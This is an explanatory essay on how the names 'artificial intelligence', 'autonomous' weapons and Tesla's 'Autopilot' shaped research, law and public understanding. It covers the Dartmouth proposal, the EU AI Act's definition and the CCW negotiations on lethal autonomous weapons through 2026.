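A few weeks before Congress opened its October 1955 hearings on automation, four American researchers wrote a proposal for a summer study of what they called "artificial intelligence". The idea and the name came from John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College. Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories signed the proposal with him. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The researchers hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

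The proposal's seven topics were less unified than its title implied. They included networks of artificial neurons and the role of randomness in creative thinking, but also a way of measuring how complex a calculation is, which matters for any computer program. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) says the name was a marketing term from the outset, one that grouped diverse problems together and appealed to a funding agency. That seems fair, though most grant proposals need a name that does this. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what McCarthy remembered asking for.

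### Why McCarthy chose the name

McCarthy explained his choice several times, always decades later, and stressed different things. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he recalls editing a collection of papers with Shannon, who wanted a modest title. They called it *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so when he had to name the summer project, he decided to "nail the flag to the mast".

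McCarthy gave another motive for the name in a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that he wanted to escape association with cybernetics. He thought cybernetics concentrated too much on analog feedback, whereas he wanted to program digital computers. He also did not want to have to either accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him. *What's in a name?* (Mishra, 2024) collects colleagues' memories of Wiener that make this easy to understand. One recalled that Wiener would snore through a lecture and then ask an awkward question in the discussion. In the Computer History Museum's later *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy explained the name only by saying "I had to call it something".

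These accounts are compatible, and in all of them McCarthy was thinking about other researchers. He was naming a summer project for about a dozen colleagues and one foundation, and he doesn't mention considering how judges or ministers would understand the term.

The historian Margaret Boden, quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, describes considerable disagreement at Dartmouth over whether to call the field cybernetics, automata studies, complex information processing, machine intelligence or artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon favoured "complex information processing" and kept it for some years. McCarthy, who had proposed "artificial intelligence", later remarked that the organisations that resisted the name longest had contributed little to the subject. His remark is hard to reconcile with the work of Newell and Simon, whose group came to Dartmouth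 with a working program that proved theorems in logic, while McCarthy and Minsky, by McCarthy's own account, came with theories.

### What each name would have measured

A field's name suggests what its members are trying to do, and so how to judge whether they have succeeded. The researchers at Dartmouth left no agreed list of criteria for success, but one can infer the criteria from the work each name covered.

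"Cybernetics" comes from the Greek word for a steersman, who keeps a ship on course. A cybernetician would probably have asked how well a machine corrects its errors and stays stable, and would have counted the people around the machine as part of the system. Researchers in "automata studies" would have wanted theorems about what a class of abstract machines can and cannot do, like those in Stephen Kleene's contribution to the 1956 volume. "Complex information processing" suggests asking whether a program can complete a complicated task. Newell and Simon, who studied human behaviour as well, would also have wanted to know whether the program took the same steps as a person.

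The name "artificial intelligence" makes any task that people need intelligence to do a target, and human performance the obvious test of success. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls AI a discipline named after its unobtainable objective. He contrasts it with business computing, which IBM promoted in the same decade as "electronic data processing". Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM said that name implied providing relevant facts on time, and people did not judge payroll systems by whether they were as clever as clerks.

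It is much less clear that another name would have changed the research. Mishra guesses that the name "cybernetics" would have drawn more attention to systems that combine people and machines, and caused less hype and fear.

According to Haigh's history, from the 1970s to the 1990s "AI" meant mainly programs that manipulate symbols according to rules, while researchers on neural networks called their work "pattern recognition" or "machine learning". People have since come to use "AI" for neural networks. Haigh finds that whether people called a piece of work AI depended more on who did it and who paid for it than on its technical content. The name cannot have determined the field's methods, since it stayed in use through a nearly complete change in them, but it may have helped to keep the goal of matching human abilities in place.

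McCarthy believed the name had helped with money and recognition. He recalled that when he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958 that they wanted an AI laboratory, Wiesner was enthusiastic and did not stare at them blankly. But in a fuller account in 2007, McCarthy said they had asked for a room, a secretary, two programmers and a keypunch, and Wiesner had offered six graduate students as well. Wiesner had already promised to support six mathematics students from a large military contract and did not know what to do with them. McCarthy attributed the larger sums that followed to similar luck, since the defence research agency ARPA had new money to spend and the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was there to argue for computing.

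The name could also be a liability. In 1984 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, predicted that if the boom of that decade collapsed, everybody would hurriedly rename their projects. Haigh says this had happened by 1989.

### A program called UNDERSTAND

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized the names researchers gave to parts of their programs, rather than the name of the field. Programmers use readable labels, or mnemonics, to remember what each part is for, but the labels don't affect how the program runs. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has therefore assumed what the experiment was supposed to show, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince someone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

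McDermott called such labels wishful mnemonics. The phrase has lasted, and *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who counts the lure of such labels among the standard fallacies in thinking about AI. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, summarises McDermott's purpose as keeping AI credible by stopping researchers from repeating mistakes caused by sloppy thinking. McDermott ended by calling most AI workers responsible people.

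This is an unusually careful version of the accuracy claim. McDermott presumes the researcher guilty only "until proven innocent", so what a program does can justify its name.

### From the laboratory to the benefits office

In *The Language Labyrinth*, the German computer scientist Rainer Rehak (2021) examines what happens when such words are used outside the laboratory. Each artificial neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a signal if the total exceeds a threshold. During "training", a procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the network produces satisfactory outputs for a set of examples. Rehak would call this configuring a program. People who learn, by contrast, have motives, teachers and a culture, and they can get bored and refuse to go on, which a network never does. He similarly objects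 to "deciding", because a system that responds to its inputs cannot reflect on what it is doing and conclude that it should stop.

He then describes how the words spread. Specialists use them among themselves as technical terms, which does no harm. Companies repeat them in publicity without the technical meaning. Journalists and the writers of executive summaries rely on the publicity because it is easier to read than the scientific papers. The words then appear in politicians' briefings, think-tank papers and management magazines, whose readers take them in the everyday sense. An official who believes that a system can "understand" a case or "interpret" facts sees no obstacle to letting it decide on social benefits, teach children or judge court cases, and companies are eager to sell such systems. Once a system is in use, people also find it harder to say who is responsible, because a computer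 that "acts" cannot answer for its actions as a person must.

Rehak's best evidence concerns the early steps. When Google published images from its Deep Dream software in 2015, it wrote that the network "makes decisions" and learns like a child, and Rehak says reporters widely adopted this language. He doesn't identify any official who bought a system because of it. Officials can also hand over sensitive decisions without this vocabulary. In the late 2010s, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with the income they had reported to the welfare office, and wrongly demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of them. The scheme used simple averaging, and the government adopted it to save money, which did not require believing that a machine understood anyone.

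Rehak suggests replacing "learning" with "changing configuration", "decision" with "calculation", and "intelligent" with "automated". He would drop "agency" and "autonomy". He accepts that scientists will not give up established terms among themselves, so he asks them to change their wording mainly in journalism, political hearings and work with other disciplines. He argues that these terms otherwise "pre-structure" social negotiation over how people use the technology.

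The European Parliament published a short briefing on the question, *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?*, in June 2021, a few months before his chapter appeared. It observes that the term "AI" relies on a metaphor for a human quality. It also makes a version of the selection claim, that metaphors usefully highlight some features of a subject but are so powerful that people may struggle to discuss the subject in other terms. It asks whether new metaphors could help Europeans describe more ambitious aims for AI and "new criteria for success", which is close to the question the Dartmouth group had left open.

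### The definition in the EU AI Act

The European Commission had proposed the AI Act about seven weeks before the briefing came out. The Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024 with "artificial intelligence" still in the title. Article 3 defines an "AI system" in one long sentence that does not use the word "intelligence" outside the term itself.

| Phrase | What it covers | What it leaves out or open |
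|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | Anything that runs on a computer, including software inside a device | The staff, targets and procedures of the office that uses it |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems that work with some independence from people | How much independence is enough |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Systems that keep changing in use and, because of "may", those that do not | Nothing, since the feature is optional |
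| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that someone wrote down and goals that a system acquired from data | Whose goals they are |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Machine learning, and programs that reason from encoded knowledge | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Scores, generated text, advice and automatic rulings, given as examples | Whether a person reviews the result |
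| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Nearly any output that someone uses | Very little |

The act's definition of AI depends mainly on the word "infers". According to the act's introductory recitals, inference separates AI from simpler traditional software, and the definition should not cover systems that merely execute rules "defined solely by natural persons". One example of an excluded system in the Commission's February 2025 guidelines is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the positions by a fixed formula. Yet McCarthy and his colleagues spent years on such programs, and he regarded them as AI.

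Earlier European definitions used more verbs that usually describe people, and they also mentioned people more. The Commission's expert group on AI, in a definition that *Artificial Intelligence as Socio Historical Formation* quotes, described systems "designed by humans" that act by perceiving their environment and interpreting data. The Commission's 2021 proposal referred to "human-defined objectives". The final text omits the perceiving and interpreting, as well as the people who design the system and set its goals. This matters less than it might, because the act places its duties on the companies and public bodies that supply or use the systems, not on the systems themselves.

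The act is also evidence against the last step in Rehak's account. It attaches extra obligations to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's entitlement to public benefits or help judges interpret the law. These are among the uses he feared officials would approve with little scrutiny. Lawmakers who had absorbed the vocabulary of autonomy, inference and decisions became more cautious about such uses, and the word "intelligence" may have helped to alarm them.

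The systems that the AI Act's definition excludes are a better example of a word making a difference. A scheme like Robodebt, in which people write the formula and a computer applies it, would probably fall outside the act even though it decides on benefits. The General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2016, instead gives people rights over significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", whatever technique the computer uses. Unlike a law about automated decisions, a law about artificial intelligence has to separate intelligent from ordinary software, and its drafters have to leave out some harmful systems. Interests also influenced where the boundary went, since member states pressed for a narrow definition to avoid burdening simple software, but there was a boundary to argue about because the law was about artificial intelligence.

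### Replacement terms and the policies that go with them

Several critics have offered other words, and each comes with its own idea of what governments should do.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed in 2025 that people think of AI as "normal technology". They mean a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform a society but does so over decades, as firms and institutions learn to use it. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence that might escape human control. If they are right, governments should build resilience (the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them), gather evidence, and strengthen the regulators they already have. On this view, restrictions on who may develop powerful models look excessive and even harmful, because they concentrate power in a few companies. The word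 "normal" also makes it harder to argue for an emergency measure such as a pause in AI development. Someone who thinks a single laboratory could cause a catastrophe will object that the term assumes there is no such danger.

Political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans argued in *Science* the same year that large models are a "cultural and social technology". They compare them with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. The comparison draws attention to the writers and artists whose work went into a model and to whether they get anything in return. It also raises the question of whether everyone will end up reading the same bland summaries. It favours policies on payment, cultural variety and new institutions, comparable to the editors and libel law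 that societies developed after adopting print. Because a library does not carry out long tasks without supervision, the comparison is less useful to a regulator worried about software that does.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, would remove anthropomorphic language, which attributes human capacities to a machine, from everyday speech as well as from science and journalism. They object to verbs of thought such as "reason" and "recognise", to verbs of communication such as "ask" and "tell", and to sentences that make the system the actor, such as one in which a chatbot "helps" students. They also reject "ignore", because it implies that the system can pay attention. They want writers to name the people involved, say what those people use the system for, and describe its inputs and outputs. They accept calling a model "good for" a task but not "good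 at" it, because "good at" credits the model with a skill. They developed similar advice with Peter Zukerman in the same year.

This wording supports holding developers liable for what their systems produce and testing each product for a particular use. It also supports changes to design, since Bender and Inie criticise chatbots that refer to themselves as "I". But it makes some dangers awkward to describe. A researcher studying whether a model will conceal information from its developers has to use a word like "conceal" or a long description that few officials would follow.

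Rewording a description can also add a judgment to it. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* rewrites the sales pitch of Predictim, a company that scanned babysitters' social media posts and rated the sitters for parents, in less glamorous terms, so that the company now makes "highly serious accusations" about candidates by using "flawed and inaccurate tools". This version would inform a parent better than the original, but it does so by adding that the product does not work. "Automated", the word Rehak recommends, is hardly neutral either, given Resnikoff's argument that managers' use of "automation" hid their own decisions.

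### Whether "intelligence" is still a metaphor

McCarthy never accepted that "artificial intelligence" was a figure of speech. When an interviewer in 2007 mentioned using computers to imitate intelligence, he objected to the word "imitate". He understood intelligence as the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them. The meanings of words do widen in this way. In the early 1950s, "computer" could still mean a person who did calculations by hand, like the young women at General Electric's Evendale plant, but the word now applies literally to a laptop.

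The defenders' case is much stronger now that AI systems prove major theorems that had been open for decades. Other software has checked many of these proofs line by line. The Dartmouth proposal asked for machines that could solve problems then reserved for humans, and a clearer example would be hard to find. The proofs also pass McDermott's test, because their correctness does not depend on whether the program is named UNDERSTAND or G0034. A mathematician who reads a correct proof of a famous conjecture has good reason to say that the program carries out some part of mathematical reasoning.

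Some of the criticism of the name is now out of date. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* warns that calling language models AI leads customers to expect capabilities they lack, but the models keep gaining those capabilities. Rehak wrote that artificial networks have hundreds or thousands of neurons, which was already far too low for the largest models of 2021.

Bender and Inie argue that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. They may be right if the word means having a mind like a human one. But then no proof or test result could count against their claim, and their disagreement with McCarthy is over what the word means. McCarthy had complained of this problem many years earlier, in a review of a philosopher who denounced AI without making clear whether there was any activity in which programs must always perform worse than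 people.

A narrower version of the accuracy claim holds. Human abilities tend to come together: someone who can prove a hard theorem can usually also follow a simple story and notice when a question makes no sense. A machine may have one of these abilities without the others, so a buyer who infers one from another may be badly wrong. Testing the system on the task in question, as McDermott would have advised, avoids this mistake.

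The selection claim holds however capable the machines are. The word "intelligence" draws attention to a system's capability, and a buyer can learn everything about that without learning who chose the system's goals, whose work it was trained on or who will answer for its mistakes. If a benefits office installed a system that could prove theorems, a claimant the system turned down would still need to know why and have someone to appeal to. Likewise, a brilliant mathematician can stop someone's housing benefit only if a public body gives her that power and supervises how she uses it.

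## "Autonomous" weapons: defining what a treaty would cover

The EU AI Act mentions "varying levels of autonomy" without specifying how much autonomy is enough, and it exempts military systems. Diplomats in Geneva have faced the same question about weapons in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates their discussion of "lethal autonomous weapons systems" to a 2013 mandate. A treaty that defines that term broadly would cover guns that navies have used since 1980, while a narrow enough definition would cover no existing weapons.

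### From states to persons to machines

"Autonomy" combines the Greek words for "self" and "law". In *Normgiving Technology?*, the philosopher Bruno Gransche starts from its ancient meaning, the right of a state to make its own laws, free of foreign rule and of tyranny at home. Immanuel Kant applied the word to persons rather than states. He held that rational beings are autonomous because they both make the moral law and are subject to it. Autonomous people still grow up among traditions and pressures, but they can accept a rule as binding on them or reject it. They can even agree that a rule holds for everyone and break it just this once, which Gransche thinks no robot could do.

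Engineers then changed the word's meaning again. By an autonomous machine, they mostly mean one that works without anyone monitoring or interrupting it. It may choose its own route to a goal or adjust to its surroundings, but somebody else sets the goal. Gransche illustrates the difference with an example: a car that was autonomous in the full sense might announce that it would rather rev its engine than drive to Munich. A missile that was autonomous in this sense could refuse an order, which would make it even less useful to an army than such a car would be to a driver.

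Gransche would call many of these machines "automatic". An automatic system chooses from a fixed set of programmed alternatives by applying rules to what its sensors detect, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. Some engineers reserve "autonomous" for systems that can decide between several courses of action to reach a goal. Gransche replies that this explains one unclear word by another, because people who decide have a will and reasons for preferring one option. Even technical writers confuse the two words, and some who write about unmanned vehicles cite a well-known scale of "levels of automation" as a scale of autonomy. The term "automatic weapon" also already had another meaning, a gun that fires continuously.

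Gransche asks only that people avoid carrying conclusions from one sense of "autonomous" into another. He does not want to forbid the newer usage, since anyone who insisted on Kant's sense of the word could be challenged by someone who insisted on the older sense found in Herodotus.

In 2017, the ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio argued that the word "autonomous" leads people to credit machines with something like human autonomy, which feeds fears of uncontrollable AI. They argued that it also encourages "sociotechnical blindness", in which people overlook those who design, deploy and operate a system, and the institutions behind them. If they are right, people who call a missile autonomous will tend to forget the officer who launched it, the programmers who compiled its list of targets and the ministry that bought it.

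### Two weapons under four definitions

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles while it searches for a target and then dives into it. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, describes how it works. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It searches for radar signals, compares them with a library of hostile air-defence systems, and attacks when it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. People have decided beforehand that such radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how close a match must be, but nobody chooses which radar it hits.

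The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles and aircraft. The United States and more than twenty other countries use it. Once the crew switches it on, it searches for targets, tracks them and fires without further input.

Both weapons follow fixed rules, so both are automatic in Gransche's sense. Whether they are also autonomous depends on the definition. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* traces the most common one to a 2012 US Defense Department document. The current version, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses almost the same test, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) records an expert meeting focused on these "critical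 functions".

Chinese diplomats proposed a much higher threshold in 2018, listing five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it acts without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances or targets, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. British military doctrine of the 2010s also set a high threshold, requiring a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction".

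| Definition | The Harpy | The Phalanx |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Department | Inside; senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and again before fielding | Inside, but exempt from that approval when it defends a crewed ship under supervision |
| Red Cross | Inside; commanders would have to limit where and for how long it hunts | Inside; a crew close by can already meet most such limits |
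| China, 2018 | Outside; it attacks only radars and does not learn | Outside; its crew can switch it off |
| British doctrine, 2010s | Outside; it matches signals and understands no one's intentions | Outside, for the same reason |

Supporters of a definition do not necessarily want to ban every weapon it covers. The Red Cross would prohibit only unpredictable systems and those that target people, and would restrict the rest. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) explains that older defensive guns cause less concern because their users are beside them, can see what is happening and can turn them off, and because the guns fire at simple targets such as shells in the sky. The Harpy's targets are fairly simple too, but it finds them far from the people who launched it.

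The high thresholds made it easy for governments to oppose autonomous weapons. A weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of its target would be of little use, and the laws of war already prohibit indiscriminate attacks. China could therefore support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, as it did in 2018, without giving up anything in its arsenal. British ministers could truthfully say that they did not intend to develop such systems. A House of Lords committee complained the same year that the British definition differed from those of most other governments and limited Britain's part in the international debate.

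Both broad definitions depend on the verb "select", and Sari points out that there is no authoritative account of what selecting a target involves. When a crew sends a Harpy after hostile radars, the crew chooses a category and the munition finds a member of it. One can say that they share the selection, or that the munition does all of it. Under the American directive, a weapon is merely "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and a lawyer might stretch that phrase to cover the radars of one regiment. Gransche's objection to "deciding" applies here as well, because the drafters replaced it with another unclear word taken from human life.

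### "Killer robots" and "meaningful human control"

Human Rights Watch published a report in November 2012 subtitled *The Case against Killer Robots*, and a coalition called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots followed in 2013. The phrase "killer robots" made a technical subject easy to report and kept attention on the killing. Critics object that it brings to mind humanoid machines from films, so people look for a future danger and miss the guns and munitions already in service. The phrase also calls the robot the killer, the mistake Johnson and Verdicchio describe.

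Yet the campaigners who used it did not conclude that robots should bear the blame. They demanded "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36, a British advocacy group in the coalition, had put forward in 2013. That phrase directs attention to what people do with a weapon. A commander may keep meaningful control of a Harpy sent over a small stretch of front for twenty minutes, but perhaps not of the same munition sent over a city for an afternoon.

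The talks also moved in this direction. Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the lack of an agreed definition had hampered negotiations, but that governments agreed in 2019 that people must retain "human responsibility" for decisions to use force.

By late 2025 the negotiators had expanded the idea into instructions. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this draft, commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. People should ensure that a system cannot significantly change its own mission, and that either someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. The *Rolling text* also states that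 the laws of war impose obligations on states and individuals, "not on machines". Whatever effect the word "autonomous" has on newspaper readers, it had not led these diplomats to overlook the people involved in using the weapons.

Critics of "meaningful human control" usually say it is vague. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, calls it an abstraction that gives people little guidance on what they must do in a concrete case. The Pentagon prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", and American officials have argued that a weapon can carry out a commander's intention faithfully without a person controlling it manually.

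Sari also objects more specifically to the Red Cross's version of the idea. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target legally, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. A crew that has picked out its target can do all four before firing, but a crew that sends out a weapon to find a target has nothing to confirm until the weapon detects something, which in Sari's example could be an ice-cream van. The Red Cross holds that people must make every legal determination themselves, and must therefore do so before activation. Sari replies that by this reasoning nobody could ever lawfully use an autonomous weapon, a conclusion the Red Cross does not accept.

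The Red Cross proposes strict limits on targets, time and area because they would make it realistic for a commander to judge an attack in advance. In a small zone where only the enemy operates radars, a commander may well know enough before launch. This becomes less likely as the zone grows and the flight lengthens, which is a reason to set the limits tightly.

### The wording of September 2026

The experts met informally from 2014 and as a formal group from 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2023 the parties asked the group to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Its members spent much of the next three years on the definition. In November 2024 they provisionally agreed that it would cover systems that "identify and/or select" a target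 and engage it. They dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists two revisions of the definition on successive days in September 2025 and a further note from the Chair the day after.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its report by consensus. Paragraph 25, which Sari examines in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". To qualify, the combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", do so in a way that causes death, and need no "intervention by a human being operating the system".

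The word "capable" makes the definition broad. In a United Nations transcript of the session, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters, and that the group had considered proposals of that kind and not adopted them. The primary function of a Phalanx gun is to stop missiles, which carry no one, but it can also shoot down an aircraft with a pilot aboard, so it appears to be covered.

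The Chair also recorded an understanding that when planners order an attack on a particular formation they have identified themselves, they have chosen a "specific group of targets", and the weapon they use can fall outside the definition. The definition still covers a weapon that finds its own targets within a class the planners chose, such as a Harpy sent to search an area. The case is less clear when the crew send a Harpy against a single battery they have already located, because people chose the group but the munition can still search.

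Sari is most doubtful about "operating together". Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, which he reads as excluding, for example, a weather station whose data help a missile battery that could fire without them. The new phrase might cover any networked sensor that can contribute to an attack, and governments might then have to legally review equipment that is not a weapon. The Chair said the new words meant the same as the old but avoided terms that delegations understood differently.

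The Chair removed one paragraph because delegations could not agree on its verb. In the December draft, it said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final week, the Chair explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but accepted the text, and France reminded everyone that the text was not a treaty.

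The language on human control also remained, but with reservations. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the final session, Bonnie Docherty asked delegates to put the word "human" before both "judgment" and "control". Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon.

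### The decision of November 2026

The parties then had to decide what to do with the text. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans from October. Seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027, while Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed 30 days over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) lists the seven countries as Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

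Neither plan succeeded. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian's account, reports that an all-night session ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November. The 128 parties agreed that the experts should "elaborate by consensus" an instrument during 2027 and 2028. After 13 years of discussion, governments will begin to develop rules, but they have put off deciding whether the rules will be binding.

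The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding law. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) is closer to the Red Cross's view. The definition is also provisional. Turkey noted that paragraph 25 is without prejudice to future understandings, and the equivalent clause in the December draft allowed whole types of system to be excluded later. Governments have not yet decided whether to prohibit weapons that target people, a question Docherty was willing to leave for the negotiations. One country can still block agreement on any of these points.

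### What held the talks up

The dispute over the definition arguably delayed agreement, as Work said in 2021. In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) named the definition and human control as key areas of disagreement, and thought the experts might well fail to reach consensus on the remaining issues. Diplomats who disagree about whether a treaty would cover the Phalanx can hardly judge what they would give up by joining it.

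The events of autumn 2026 suggest that the definition should not take too much of the blame. The experts reached consensus in September, but in November the same governments, with the same definition in front of them, could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient foundation for negotiations. More than 70 states supported negotiating on the basis of the group's work. In November, the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia raised procedural points and maintained that existing law was enough. The main objections were not about the meaning of "autonomous". A Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March, six months before the experts agreed on their wording, had already described both countries as opposing new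 binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient. This record fits well with the objection that states' interests explain the deadlock.

The definition may not be settled, however. Governments may have accepted paragraph 25 because it did not bind them. Turkey joined the consensus but insisted that the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. If the next text might become law, delegations will have more reason to argue over "capable" and "operating together", and those that want to delay can use the open questions to do so.

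An earlier dispute in the same forum helps to separate the two causes. In 2011 the CCW parties failed to agree on a protocol about cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, even though these weapons are easy to picture. Countries that wanted a ban had already gone outside the CCW and adopted their own convention in 2008, with a detailed definition that excluded certain weapons. The United States, Russia and China did not join. A consensus rule and a few unwilling military powers can evidently produce deadlock without a confusing term, and governments that want a treaty can usually write a definition.

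The word "autonomous" has probably had more influence on what the talks cover. Because an autonomous weapon is one that acts without intervention, the discussion leaves out decision-support systems, which recommend targets for a person to approve or reject. Sari considers this distinction sound, since such a system informs a decision and does not itself apply force. But an officer who has a few seconds to approve each recommendation may contribute less judgement than the crew of a Harpy did when it chose the area and the kind of target. The Reuters report mentions growing concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. If the parties had agreed in 2013 to discuss "automated targeting", the talks would have covered both kinds of system, though governments that rely on decision-support software would surely have tried to narrow the subject. In the December draft,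 the experts asked states to guard against automation bias, people's tendency to trust what a machine suggests, but only in autonomous weapons. The danger is at least as great when an officer approves targets from a list.

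## "Autopilot": a product name and who must watch the road

The driver of a partly automated car, like an officer who approves targets from a list, has to watch for mistakes by a machine that is usually right. Tesla introduced a driver-assistance system called "Autopilot" in 2014 and a more ambitious one called "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016. Both could steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver had to watch the road the whole time. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, eventually ruled that the names were misleading. By then researchers had measured what drivers inferred from "Autopilot", so there is better evidence of its effect on people than of the effects of "automation" or "autonomous weapon".

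### What the driver still has to do

Carmakers and regulators grade automated driving on a scale devised by SAE International, an engineering standards body. In *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, explains the scale roughly as follows:

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
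|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the driving | All of it |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road constantly, ready to take over |
| 3 | All the driving, including watching the road | Stands by in case the system fails or asks for help |
| 4 | All the driving, in certain places or conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
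| 5 | All the driving, everywhere | Nothing |

Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were both Level 2 systems, which require the driver to watch the road. At Level 3, the car takes over that job. This is the most important boundary between levels, but it is hard to detect while driving. On a clear motorway, a Level 2 car keeps its lane and distance just as a Level 3 car would. The difference appears when the Level 2 system misses something, such as a lorry crossing the road, and gives no warning because its designers assumed the driver would be looking. Drivers therefore have to rely on other sources, such as the manual, the dashboard alerts, the salesperson or the product's name, to learn that they must watch the road.

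According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, Tesla long maintained that the name "Autopilot" was a comparison with aircraft, in which the system does most of the flying but still needs a pilot. This is accurate about aviation, where an autopilot holds the heading, altitude and speed that the pilots select, or follows a route they have entered, while they monitor it and disconnect it if it does not work as expected. Anyone who knows this could reasonably think "Autopilot" a fair name for a Level 2 system.

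The comparison leaves out the conditions that make autopilot work in the air. Airline pilots train for years, practise handling failures in simulators and normally fly in pairs. At cruising height, they often have time to work out what has gone wrong. A driver may have had no training with the system and may have two seconds to prevent a crash. In everyday English, people who do something "on autopilot" do it without thinking, so a pilot and a car buyer can draw nearly opposite conclusions from the same word. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, named overreliance on the system as a factor in a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. Board member Christopher Hart added that drivers might conclude from the name that they need not pay any attention.

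### Five names over the telephone

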